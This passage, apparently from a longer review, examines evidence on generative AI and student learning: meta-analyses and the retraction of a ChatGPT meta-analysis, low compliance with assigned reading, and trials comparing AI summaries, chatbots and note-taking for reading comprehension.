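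A random-effects average allows the true effect to vary between trials. The researcher estimates this variation and adds it to each trial's squared standard error before calculating the weights. In a common method, she squares each trial's distance from 0.10, multiplies the square by the trial's simple weight, and adds the results: 25 × 0.4² + 100 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.3² = 17. She subtracts 2, the number of trials minus one, because chance alone would produce about that much. She then divides the remaining 15 by a scaling factor that depends on the weights, here about 133, to get an estimated variation of 0.1125. The small trial's new weight is 1 / (0.04 + 0.1125), or 6.6, and the other two trials each get 1 / (0.01 + 0.1125), or 8.2.

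The average is now 0.18 SD, with a 95 percent interval from −0.23 to 0.59. The small trial has 29 percent of the weight, up from 11 percent. The extra weight on small trials can inflate the average if those with disappointing results tend to go unpublished, which is known as publication bias.

The average of 0.18 SD would also mislead any school that relied on it. A school that bought the tutor could expect a gain of 0.3 SD or more, while a school that let students use the chatbot for homework could expect a loss.

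### Fourteen trials with unaided tests

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomized studies, leaving out their own experiment, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.29). They included a study only if it assigned participants at random, compared AI with no AI, tested everyone without AI, and had at least 50 participants, all students. It also had to report an effect in standard deviations and its standard error, or enough information to calculate them.

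These rules make the result much more credible than most pooled estimates, because students couldn't use AI on any of the tests. The rules also exclude the Harvard, British and Taipei trials, because their comparison groups received another active form of teaching. The 14 studies covered about 5,300 students. Four were on medicine or dentistry, three were on programming, and only five involved school-age children. At least half lasted two weeks or less.

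Contractor and Reyes first combined the estimates within each study, so that each study counted once. In the Turkish math trial, this combined the results for GPT Base (−0.19 SD) and GPT Tutor (−0.01 SD), although the trial's main finding was the difference between them. Hou and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates review construction engineering with an AI assistant or with lecture slides. Compared with students who used slides, those who used the assistant without guidance scored 0.09 SD higher, and those given a structured way of prompting it scored 0.86 SD higher. The overall average therefore doesn't show much about how well AI works with or without guidance.

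The list also seems to be incomplete. Barcaui's trial in Brazil, which found a loss of 0.68 SD, appears to meet all seven rules but isn't included. The machine learning trial by Anand and Idan, which found a gain, is also missing. Adding only Barcaui's trial would lower the average to around 0.14 or 0.15 SD, which wouldn't change the conclusion much.

### The retracted estimate

A much larger estimate had already shaped the public debate. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, reporting that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD and recommending it for students at various grade levels. A gain that large would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 81st, and it is almost three times the average gain from human tutoring.

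Within days, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* and found that the evidence for a benefit disappeared once they corrected for publication bias. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) report in *LLAMA LIMA* that the corrected estimate was 0.37 SD, which is compatible with that finding if the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

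Ingebrigtsen and Lukic (2025), in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, reported many mistakes in the data that Wang and Fan had taken from the original studies. They corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks, then asked the journal to consider a retraction. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), Ingebrigtsen and Lukic also thought Wang and Fan's own chart of the results implied an effect closer to 0.5.

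The underlying studies had problems too. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, found that the 51 included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a study with no proper control group and another meta-analysis. They then examined 46 comparisons between students with and without ChatGPT:

- In only four did both groups clearly get the same kind of teaching apart from ChatGPT. In 17 they did not, and 16 of those differences favored the ChatGPT group. For example, if one group gets feedback from ChatGPT and the other gets no feedback, the feedback itself may explain the gain. The other 25 lacked enough detail to judge.
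- In eight, the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test, so the result was assisted performance.
- Ten had no direct measure of learning, and often relied on students' own ratings instead.

An earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.70 SD, but it offers little independent support for Wang and Fan's result because it included 31 of their 51 studies. Weidlich and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, had criticized this literature for vague treatments, poorly matched control groups and tests with no clear link to lasting learning. They warned that pooled effects could either overstate or understate ChatGPT's benefits.

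The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on April 22, 2026, because discrepancies in the analysis undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions. By then it had spread widely. Riedman's *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn* reports over 500,000 reads and about 280 citations in its first year, while Plagiarism Today puts the citations at more than 500. The reanalysis that appeared six days after the paper got far less attention.

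### Newer averages

Careful researchers still get different averages. Strohmaier and colleagues update their meta-analysis of AI in math education every two months and remove studies when they find errors in them. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of students learning to program.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average effect (SD) | 95 percent interval |
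|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes, several subjects | 14 | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues, math | 37 | 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| Maier and colleagues, programming | 10 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

The math average is probably too high. Seventeen of the 37 studies didn't assign anyone at random, and the 12 that randomized individual students averaged 0.35 SD. Strohmaier and colleagues also estimate that the true effect varies across studies with a standard deviation of 0.42. If those effects follow a bell curve, AI lowered math scores in about one study in nine, despite the large average gain.

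### Stanford's review of the strongest studies

Walker and colleagues at Stanford select the studies that can show cause and effect and compare their findings, rather than calculating an average. By the end of June 2026, Stanford's repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, 868 of them new since the previous review. The researchers narrowed these to 201 that were randomized trials or used a carefully chosen comparison group. A language model then rated most of the 201 on eight criteria, such as whether the groups were similar at the start, and rejected any paper that got the lowest rating on one of them. Researchers read the remaining 97 papers and accepted 32. Adding 20 from the earlier review gives 52 strong papers, about 3 percent of the repository.

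Walker and colleagues found that AI helped more often when students used it for explanations, practice or feedback than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one trial with 58 American high school students, those who studied neuroscience with an AI program that adapted a textbook and added quizzes scored higher than those who used an ordinary digital textbook, both right away and three to seven days later. In 12 American schools, sixth graders who used an AI reading and writing program scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state test than students with standard lessons.

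Other gains didn't last even that long. In a trial in Turkey with 28,833 students in an online economics course, personalized AI study messages slightly raised midterm scores but not final exam scores. Twenty-two American programmers worked on tasks with either the AI assistant GitHub Copilot or a human partner. Copilot improved their work at first, but not when they repeated the tasks alone a week later.

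Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and only five of the 28 new papers on student use came from American elementary, middle or high schools. Most papers in the repository are preprints, which no journal has reviewed. The language model may also have rejected some good studies. Simply counting the findings would give the 22 programmers as much weight as the 28,833 economics students.

Twelve of the 52 papers cover AI for teachers, which can also affect students. In a trial with 193 Turkish teachers, some got a chatbot to help with lesson planning and other work. Their students were less motivated and less confident than the other teachers' students. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of the lower-performing teachers.

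### Why the results differ

Maier and colleagues compared ten programming studies, three of which let students use AI during the final exam. Of the factors they examined, this difference in exam rules best explained why the results varied.

The measured gain also depends on the comparison group. In the math studies, the average gain was 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, but only 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. A school could take these results as a reason to buy an AI tutor but keep its teachers.

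Study time also varies, since some researchers fix it and others let students stop when they like. Lawson and colleagues couldn't tell whether study time was equal in 28 of the 46 comparisons they examined.

Longer programs seem to produce larger gains in math. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.39 SD after one hour of sessions and another 0.14 SD each time the hours double, which would give about 0.8 SD after eight hours. But in the Chinese county, students who spent more hours a week with AI lost more, probably because they chose how to spend those hours, while researchers or teachers organized the hours in the math studies. Only three of the 37 math studies tested students after a delay.

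Age may also matter. The average was 0.83 SD for students up to the end of primary school and 0.33 SD for those in secondary school. The averages show no clear trend by AI model, at 0.42 SD for models from 2022, 0.40 for 2024 and 0.74 for 2025. Newer models can explain more, but they can also do more of students' homework for them. Strohmaier and colleagues looked at each of these factors separately and warn that they may overlap, for example if the studies of young children were also the ones with the most teacher support.

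### How a gain and a loss can both be true

The pooled trials and the Chinese study measured different things. Most of the trials gave students AI for a set task or course, often under supervision. In the Chinese study, Strömberg and colleagues followed teenagers for up to 30 months while they could use any chatbot for their homework at home. A student could learn more from an hour of study with AI and still fall behind because she used it to avoid most of her homework.

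One of the 14 pooled studies took place in a similar setting. Dai and colleagues (2025) gave tenth graders at a Chinese high school AI hints and feedback on their regular physics homework for five weeks. On the unaided final exam, these students scored 0.03 to 0.21 SD higher than students without the AI, differences too small to distinguish from chance. They didn't score lower, but their tool helped them with their homework, while students in the county could have a chatbot finish it. The county's losses may also be overstated, because students there decided for themselves whether and when to start using AI.

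A trial could test these explanations by randomly assigning schools to one of four homework arrangements for a year. Students would do their homework either in supervised study halls of fixed length or at home for as long as they liked. In each setting, half the schools would allow chatbots and half would forbid them, and all students would take the same closed-book exams at the end.

If AI helps students learn but also tempts them to outsource their work, scores should rise when students use chatbots in the study halls and fall when they use them at home. If scores rose in both settings, the losses in China would probably be due to which students took up AI, or to conditions specific to that county. If scores fell in both, the gains from short trials probably don't last through a year of schoolwork.

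Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two arrangements would take about 20 schools in each, or 80 across all four arrangements. This assumes 100 students per school, typical differences between schools, and earlier test scores that predict most of the variation in exam results. The ban on chatbots at home would be the hardest part to enforce. If half the students under the ban used chatbots anyway, the measured difference would shrink by about half, and the researchers would need about four times as many schools.

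## Why students skip assigned reading

Students skipped some of their homework long before chatbots could do it for them. Reading was the easiest homework to skip because students didn't have to hand anything in and could still look prepared in class. Reading compliance, the share of students who do the assigned reading before class, was already low in the 1990s.

### How researchers measure reading

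Burchfield and Sappington (2000), in *Compliance with Required Reading Assignments*, found that compliance in psychology classes "declined dramatically" between 1981 and 1997, although it was better in higher-level classes. They used surprise quizzes taken by 910 students, according to *It's a lot to take in*, an article on undergraduates' experiences with reading. Walden and Khan (2025), in *Graduate Student Completion and Comprehension of Assigned Readings*, report that only about a third of the students did all the reading, and connect this with the rise of online summaries. But the decline began about ten years before the web existed, so online summaries can't have started it.

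Hoeft (2012), in *Why University Students Don't Read*, asked students in two first-year seminar classes at a small Midwestern university whether they read their assignments, and 46 percent said they did. Only 55 percent of those students showed even the most basic comprehension of the reading, which is about 25 percent of all the students (0.46 × 0.55).

Other estimates are similar. Faculty Focus' *Getting Students to Do the Reading* reports that 20 to 30 percent of students have done the reading on any given day, and Central Michigan University (2026) puts the figure at about 20 percent. However, writers on teaching often take such numbers from older papers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

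Digital textbooks allow a third method, because the software records which pages a student opens and for how long. infoDOCKET's *New Research Article* (2015) describes a study by Reynol Junco and Candrianna Clem of 236 students at Texas A&M University–San Antonio, who averaged nearly 7.5 hours of reading over a 16-week semester. The median was only 169 minutes, or less than 11 minutes a week, according to EdSurge's *When Textbooks Read You* (2015), so a few heavy readers raised the average a lot. Gyllen, Stahovich and Mayer (2018) found almost the same in a ten-week engineering course, where students spent an average of 1.9 hours, or about 11 minutes a week, on the textbook's explanations and another 1.4 hours on its worked examples.

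These methods give different rates because they measure different things. Suppose a student opens a 30-page chapter on Monday night, reads 12 pages in half an hour, and finishes it the weekend before the exam. She may tell a researcher that she does the reading, since she does eventually finish it. She may fail a surprise quiz on Tuesday if the questions come from page 20. The log would record 30 minutes for that week, or 90 if she left the page open while making dinner.

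Each method also has its own errors. Hoeft's check suggests that students overstate their reading when they expect a professor to disapprove. A quiz can fail someone who read and forgot, or pass someone who guessed well. A log misses a student who reads a printed copy. Page views are harder still to interpret, because they don't show whether the student read the page. EDUCAUSE Review's *Student Engagement with E-Texts* (2017) reports that 7,167 students at Indiana University looked at their textbooks again after a course had ended. They were 13 percent of all students and made 1.6 percent of all page views. Those figures imply about 350 page views per student over four years, across all their courses with digital textbooks.

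The wording of the question also affects the reported rate. The Teaching Professor's *Students Aren't Doing the Reading* describes a genetics course in which researchers asked students every week how much of the pre-lecture reading they had done. Over the whole course, 54.4 percent of the answers were none of it and 33.3 percent were some of it, which leaves only about 12 percent for all of it. A student who skims half a chapter can answer "some" here, but a yes-or-no question would push her toward yes. No single compliance rate is therefore correct, but by every method, most students don't finish most of the reading before class.

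### Lack of time, hard texts and missing rewards

Students mostly say they skip readings because they lack time. *Reading at university in the time of GenAI* (Corbin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 philosophy students at three Australian universities. Seventy-nine percent agreed it was important to complete the readings, but 66 percent said a lack of time got in the way. Forty-nine percent mentioned paid work and 43 percent their social life. A third found the texts too complicated, and only 14 percent found them uninteresting.

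Some students really do lack the time to read. At the University of Colorado Denver, 64 percent of students have jobs and 40 percent work full-time, according to De Gruyter's *From Books to Bits*. Some reading lists are too long even for students without jobs. In *Assigned Reading and Reading Rates at One Medical School*, Klatt and Klatt (2016) counted 29,239 pages of assigned reading over 71 weeks at Mercer University's medical school, or about 412 pages a week. At three minutes a page, that would take more than 20 hours a week on top of classes.

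But "no time" often means that something else came first. The reasons students gave Hoeft included putting their social lives before reading, a lack of interest in the topic, and laziness. The Teaching Professor's *Three Teachers, One Challenge* adds that even students who call reading important often treat it as optional, because they can't see how it connects to the rest of the course. They may be right that it's optional. If the lecture covers the chapter and the exam covers the lecture, a student can go to class first and then look up only what she missed. This strategy may lower her grade, since students in the Texas logs who read for longer earned higher grades, but those students probably worked harder in other ways too.

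The most persuasive evidence that rewards matter comes from courses that added them. In Hoeft's second study, three courses with first-semester students each tried a remedy that non-readers had suggested. According to a teaching note from NYIT, a university in New York, 74 percent of students did the reading in the course with quizzes and 95 percent in the course with graded journals. The figure in the first study was 46 percent, but those were different students, so the comparison is rough. Still, a few marks could hardly have had such an effect if most students had been unable to read the texts or had no time left. They may have taken the time from another course, though, and professors who add quizzes without talking to one another could be competing for the same study time.

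Difficulty is probably a bigger obstacle for weaker readers. Walden and Khan cite 2020 research by Gorzycki and colleagues that found a gap between how much students value reading and how much of it they do, especially among less proficient readers. For these students, a quiz would add a penalty without making the text easier.

### Whether students can still read whole books

Many professors believe that students have lost the stamina for long texts. *One book in three weeks?*, a 2026 Times Higher Education article, attributes this to social media and the pandemic. It adds that 40 percent of American adults read no books in 2025, and that Sweden has required its universities to track the use of course literature since January. De Gruyter's article points to standardized test preparation in high schools, which has made students more familiar with excerpts than with whole books. FE News, reporting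 research by the publisher Pearson, adds that only 39 percent of students who took the ACT, an American college entrance exam, met its benchmark for college-level reading in 2025. Nearly half of professors considered first-year students much less prepared for close reading than those before the pandemic.

None of these figures measures whether a student can finish a book. The ACT uses short passages, the figure for adults includes people who never went to college, and professors are comparing today's students with their memories of earlier ones. Pearson sells study materials, so it gains if colleges worry about reading. The decline that Burchfield and Sappington found happened at least ten years before the first iPhone, so phones can't explain it, although they may well have made the problem worse since.

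Earlier generations didn't always do the assigned reading either. *Is reading still relevant*, a student essay in The Oxford Blue, describes a teacher who sometimes relied on friends' summaries when she was a student. When she began teaching, she assigned complete texts, but this never went well, and she eventually compromised.

Some students who skip an assigned book may be able to read it at short notice. In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Why Don't Students Read?*, an anthropologist recalls a class in which no student had read enough of the assigned book to take part, and most hadn't started it. The anthropologist told them to come back when they were serious and walked out. Most of them came to the next session having finished the book. This was a single class, and the anthropologist isn't proud of the method.

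Students today probably read less, and many arrive at college with little practice in reading at length, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that they can't do it. Researchers could test this by giving similar students the same book and exam every few years, which would at least separate a loss of ability from a loss of willingness.

### What a good summary changes

Students have always had shortcuts to avoid assigned reading, such as study guides and friends' notes. A chatbot is cheaper than a study guide, works for any text and can answer questions about it, so it affects whether students read more than the older shortcuts did.

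Suppose a chapter takes a student two hours to read and adds 1.5 points to her course grade through the exam. She will spend an hour only if it earns her at least one point. An AI summary takes her 12 minutes (0.2 hours) and earns her 0.8 points. The table shows what she gains from each option, with and without a reading quiz, after subtracting one point for each hour spent. The numbers are invented.

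| Option | No quiz | 1-point quiz on the main ideas | 1.5-point quiz on details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the chapter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the chapter | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | 3.0 − 2 = 1.0 |
| Read the summary | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Without AI, the student reads the chapter only if there is a quiz. With AI, she uses the summary whether or not there is a quiz, because it earns her 0.7 points on a one-point quiz about the main ideas. She reads the chapter only if the quiz asks for details the summary leaves out and is worth enough points, and one point isn't enough.

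A summary adds 0.8 points to the exam score of a student who would have skipped the chapter and takes 0.7 points from the score of one who would have read it. If only 25 percent of a class used to read, as in Hoeft's first study, the chapter added an average of about 0.4 points across the class, and the class would do better if everyone switched to the summary. If 74 percent used to read, as in her course with quizzes, the chapter added an average of 1.1 points, and the class would do worse with the summary. Experiments would have to measure how much a summary teaches compared with the full text, and the exam doesn't measure the practice students lose in reading difficult prose.

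A student who enjoys the subject may read the chapter anyway, because she enjoys some of the two hours it takes. This fits Contractor and Reyes's model, in which students who value the knowledge itself are less likely to delegate.

### How many students use AI instead of reading

Many students use AI on their readings, but survey questions rarely cover whether they also read the text. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* found that 68 percent of the students who answered a question about their uses of AI used it to summarize information. Of those students, 77 percent did so to save time, and 71 percent summarized assigned readings and study materials, which is about 48 percent of everyone who answered the question. The 1,611 responses came from courses whose instructors volunteered to share the survey, so they may not represent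 the whole university.

British figures are similar. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Forty-nine percent had used AI to summarize an article for assessed work, and half thought this was acceptable. No question directly measured whether AI replaces reading, but one covered how students work with sources. Eight percent mostly used generative AI and rarely used webpages, textbooks, lecture notes or other traditional sources, and another 29 percent used both but relied more on AI. One student was pleased not to "have to spend as long reading textbooks" and to have a better social life as a result.

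Students may feel freer to use AI for reading than for writing. One commenter in St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use Open ended comments* (2026) calls AI unethical for assignments and tests, but not so bad for saving time on a 70-page reading.

A study that follows the same people gives better evidence that ChatGPT is replacing textbooks. Trierweiler, Zlatkin-Troitschanskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in University Students' Media Use since the Introduction of ChatGPT*, surveyed students at nine German universities between winter 2023 and summer 2025. Students rated how often they used various sources from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day). Among the 507 who answered twice, ChatGPT use rose by 1.84 points and textbook use fell by 1.1. Each extra point of ChatGPT use went with 0.36 points less textbook use. Even if that link were entirely causal, the rise in ChatGPT use would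 explain a fall of 0.66 points (1.84 × 0.36), or about 60 percent of the total. The true share could be smaller, because students were also moving on from their introductory courses, which may depend more on textbooks.

Students' use of AI also varies widely. In Corbin's survey, 45.5 percent never used it on their readings and 19.8 percent used it frequently or very frequently. Among students who spoke English at home, 54 percent never used it, compared with 10 percent of those who spoke another language. This fits the idea that some students use AI because the text is hard, although only 20 students in the survey spoke another language at home. Corbin and colleagues later interviewed 24 philosophy students, who often used AI to explain old vocabulary or check their own interpretation, according to Future Campus' *AI OK For Some Philosophy Students* (2026). Some also used it in place of the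 text when they were short of time.

*Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support* (Fu, Wester and colleagues, 2026) examined 838 prompts from chatbot conversations about course readings, which 15 undergraduates in an American course on AI submitted over eight weeks. Requests for a summary made up 30.3 percent of the prompts. The instructor required at least three prompts per reading, and students wrote exactly three in 72 percent of the sessions. Many treated the summary as their main text and went back to the original only for the parts that interested them. Fu called this "genuinely unexpected" in Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research*.

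One student in the study sorted courses by how much they mattered. For courses that didn't matter, the student would "put all of that reading in AI, barely try to understand it." The course can't show how common this is, because it required AI conversations from everyone who chose that format. But every student chose it over the alternative, a written reflection of 200 to 500 words.

### What gets students to read

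Students seem more likely to do the reading when it comes with work they have to complete. James Madison University's *Increasing Reading Compliance* (2017) describes a survey by Hatteberg and Steffy of 438 students in eight large sociology courses. Students rated announced quizzes, mandatory reading guides or questions, and required short writing assignments as the most effective ways to get them to read, and optional reading guides as the least effective. The survey recorded students' opinions and did not measure how much they read.

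Students who complete the reading don't necessarily learn from it. In Hoeft's second study, more students read when they had graded journals, but those with quizzes did better on comprehension. Perhaps students could fill a journal page after reading a small part of the text but couldn't predict which part a quiz would cover. Quizzes are also retrieval practice, so some of the gain may come from the quiz itself and not from extra reading. Hatteberg and Steffy, cited in Faculty Focus, noticed a more general weakness in the research, which is that most studies compare a technique with doing nothing, and almost any graded task will beat that.

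Reported completion rates are highest for shared annotation, in which students read a text on a website, mark passages and reply to each other's comments, usually for credit. Washington University in St. Louis' *Encouraging Completion of Assigned Reading* cites a study by Harvard physicist Eric Mazur in which over 90 percent of students did all but a few of the readings. Mazur co-founded Perusall, the company behind the platform, so the result needs independent confirmation.

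The evidence for shorter reading lists is weaker. Halving the list at Mercer would still leave about ten hours of reading a week, which a student could plausibly manage. A shorter list helps students who run out of time or find the texts too dense, but probably does little for those who don't read because skipping the reading has no consequences. It also makes the other remedies fairer, since a professor can't reasonably quiz students on 400 pages a week.

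### When AI can answer the quiz

Most of these remedies relied on students having to read the text to do the assignment. A chatbot can now answer an online quiz, write a journal entry or fill in a reading guide within seconds, and it can draft a plausible comment for a shared annotation site. Students can then earn the grade without reading, and the instructor may not notice because completion rates stay high.

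A short quiz on paper at the start of class still works as a check, since students can't use AI while they take it. But a student who has read only a summary may pass. In Justice Everywhere's *Worse than AI writing is AI reading. What can we do?*, a philosophy teacher complains that students who rely on ChatGPT may know an author's conclusion and a couple of supporting reasons, and think they have understood the view. These students could pass a quiz about the conclusion. A quiz that asks how the author answers a particular objection, or why an example on a given page matters, is harder to pass from a summary, though students could ask the chatbot for those details too.

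Chehak's *Experimenting with Reading Strategies* describes a small classroom test at Georgetown University. Half the class read a short article, and the other half used an AI tool on it. The two groups did about equally well in a general discussion, but only students who had read the article could pass the quiz afterward, even though the AI group had generated the questions with its tool. Chehak gives no numbers, and the quiz came right after the reading.

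Professors can also have students read in class. Central Michigan University suggests setting aside 10 to 15 minutes for it. Unlike with a quiz, an instructor can see that students are reading and answer questions about a hard passage while they are still working on it. But at two minutes a page, 15 minutes covers only seven or eight pages and takes 30 percent of a 50-minute class. This works better for a dense argument that benefits from slow reading than for a novel. A five-minute paper quiz in each of 28 classes takes 140 minutes, nearly three full classes, and students still have to do the reading at home.

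## Whether AI summaries help readers or replace reading

Students can use an AI summary to help them read a difficult chapter or to avoid reading it. Supporters argue that summaries help weak readers with hard texts they might otherwise give up on, and prepare other students to read by showing them what to look for. Critics argue that students remember a text because they had to pick out its main ideas and connect them, and that summaries remove the need to do this.

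Both arguments fit the same theory of reading. The psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed in 1988 that a reader takes in a text on three levels: the words, the ideas the text states, and a picture of the situation that joins those ideas to what she already knows. A passage on the Cuban Missile Crisis might say that the United States feared communism and, two paragraphs later, that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. A reader who connects the two statements understands why the United States took the missiles seriously, even if the passage never explains it.

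Klopukh (2026) explains in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* that readers spend most of their attention on the first two levels when a text is new to them, and have more left for the third, making connections, when they reread it. A student who struggles with the vocabulary may never get to the connections, so a summary could help her by making the first two levels easier. But if the summary also states the connections, she only has to read them. Fu and colleagues, who followed 15 students through a course on AI, suspect that readers who don't make the connections themselves end up with less durable understanding.

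Much depends on whether a student reads the text as well as the summary. She can read the summary before the text, ask a chatbot questions while she reads, or read only the summary.

### Notes against a chatbot in English schools

The largest classroom experiment tested a chatbot used alongside the text. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England, with sessions between March and July 2024. Pupils studied two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Three days later they took an unannounced test.

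Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot and took notes on another. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the pupils to take notes without the chatbot and the rest to take notes with it open. They could then compare each pupil's two results, which removes differences in ability between pupils. The table gives average scores for the 344 pupils in the final analysis.

| Test (maximum score) | Group 1, chatbot | Group 1, notes | Group 2, chatbot | Group 2, chatbot and notes |
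|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the passage (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension, which required connecting ideas (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Writing down everything they remembered (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Taking notes led to higher scores than using the chatbot, by 0.44 SD on facts, 0.38 on comprehension and 0.21 on free recall. Combining notes with the chatbot raised scores over the chatbot alone by only 0.13 SD on facts and 0.14 on comprehension, and not at all on free recall. Pupils who took notes worked about a minute longer, but the extra time didn't explain their higher scores.

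Combining the chatbot with note-taking probably worked less well than taking notes alone because many pupils let the chatbot write the notes. The researchers counted how many three-word sequences in each pupil's notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies. The overlap was more than 70 percent for a quarter of the pupils and more than 90 percent for one in six. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, blocking the paste function or having pupils talk to the chatbot first and then write their notes without it.

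In the first group, more pupils preferred the chatbot (42 percent) than notes (27 percent), although the chatbot was less effective. On average, the group also rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text. In the second group, a small minority preferred the chatbot alone to having both, and half of those who explained why said it did the work for them.

The trial provides less evidence about summaries than its coverage might suggest. Pupils asked the chatbot to condense the passage in only 749 of their 4,929 messages. In nearly half, they asked for information beyond the passage, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. The test covered only the passage, so pupils got no credit for anything else they learned from the chatbot.

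The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was outdated when the pupils used it and is now several generations old. A current model would explain things better and make fewer mistakes. But notes presumably help because the pupil writes them herself, and a better chatbot doesn't change that. It might give her more reason to copy. The size of the gap is therefore more likely to have changed since 2024 than the finding that notes help more.

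### What plain reading would have scored

The English trial had no condition in which pupils only read a passage. Kreijkes and colleagues left it out because they couldn't find enough schools to reach the 600 pupils they had hoped for, and they didn't want to tire the pupils they had with a third task. They also assumed that almost anything beats passive reading, which would make it too easy a comparison.

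Without a group that only read the text, the trial can't show whether the chatbot helped or hurt. Pupils with the chatbot scored 8.8 of the 20 factual points. If pupils who only read would have scored 8, the chatbot helped, but if they would have scored 9.5, it hurt. Notes did better than the chatbot either way, but a teacher deciding whether to allow a chatbot during reading would draw opposite conclusions from the two cases.

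Fischer and colleagues tested making university students wait before using an AI tutor, and they included a group that had only the text. Students who could question the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than the text-only group. Those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had expected the waiting period to help, because students need some grasp of a text to ask good questions about it. But students who had the tutor from the start asked a little at first and more as they went on, while those who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as the chat opened. Fischer and colleagues think the burst interrupted the students' reading. The gap between the two groups is uncertain (p = 0.066), but the trial gives no support for making readers wait.

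The tutor helped students most when they started out weaker and said they seldom procrastinated. This partly supports the claim that AI can help weak readers understand a text, as long as they keep working. But nobody in the trial could take notes or highlight, so the students who read without the tutor were worse off than students who can mark up a text. The test also came straight after the study session.

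Other trials of AI used alongside a text are less encouraging or harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues cite research by Pan and colleagues in which a chatbot companion made students more motivated to read but no better at it. The American high school students who learned more neuroscience from an AI-adapted textbook also got quizzes, so the adapted text may not have caused the gain.

### Summaries before and after reading

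The evidence for reading a summary first is mostly indirect. Klopukh cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Ponce and colleagues, who found that college students learned more from a text when they also had an outline of it, whether they or their instructor wrote the outline. This counts against the strictest version of the critics' argument, because an instructor's outline also selects and organizes the ideas for the reader. But the students in those studies used the outline to study a text rather than to replace it.

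Klopukh had 273 University of Maryland undergraduates read six passages of about 900 words, then either reread them, review a study guide written by ChatGPT, or review a guide with 20 blanks to fill in from a menu. The three groups did about equally well on a multiple-choice test. Students enjoyed the guides more than rereading. Those who filled in blanks were less overconfident and did better on the questions that matched the blanks.

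Students who reviewed a guide did as well overall as those who reread the full text, even though Klopukh had made sure the guides left out the answers to half of the memory questions. But all of the students had already read the full text once, so the result can't be extended to students who see only the guide.

Outside experiments, students don't always read an article before turning to a chatbot. One student in Fu's course had a chatbot break an article into nine points to see which deserved further reading, then asked ChatGPT for more detail on three of them. Two others skimmed the article first. One said this gave her the knowledge to check the chatbot's answers, and the other said her deeper questions came from skimming.

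### The summary instead of the text

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, come closest to testing a summary as a replacement. In March 2024, 195 Americans aged 18 to 22 read passages from the ACT, the college entrance exam, and answered ten questions on each without being able to look back. Every participant read one passage in the ordinary way. For another, they got only an AI summary. For two more, they had the passage with a chatbot beside it, which either answered their questions or, in the manner of Socrates, asked them questions. (They also read a fifth passage as an AI-made outline.)

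The researchers concluded that AI tools help weak readers and harm strong ones. The summary raised the average score from 45 to 55 percent among people who scored below the median on the ordinary passage, and lowered it from 83 to 67 percent among the rest.

Most of this pattern probably comes from chance in the readers' scores, not from the tools. Someone who usually gets seven questions right may get only five on the ordinary passage because she was distracted or guessed badly. The researchers would then count her as a weak reader, and when she got her usual seven on the next passage, the tool would appear to have helped her. Likewise, a reader counted as strong partly because of lucky guesses would tend to score lower on the next passage, and the tool would appear to have harmed her. This fits the results, in which all four tools seemed to help the weak group and harm the strong one.

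Etkin and colleagues also grouped people by their earlier SAT or ACT scores, which avoids the problem because luck on one passage doesn't affect those scores. The last row of the table shows the average of the three groups, weighted by size.

| Percent correct | Passage only | Summary only | Passage and chatbot that answers | Passage and chatbot that asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower SAT or ACT score (71 people) | 66.2 | 61.5 | 66.9 | 71.7 |
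| Took neither test (53) | 62.1 | 56.8 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Higher SAT or ACT score (71) | 76.5 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| Everyone | 68.8 | 62.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |

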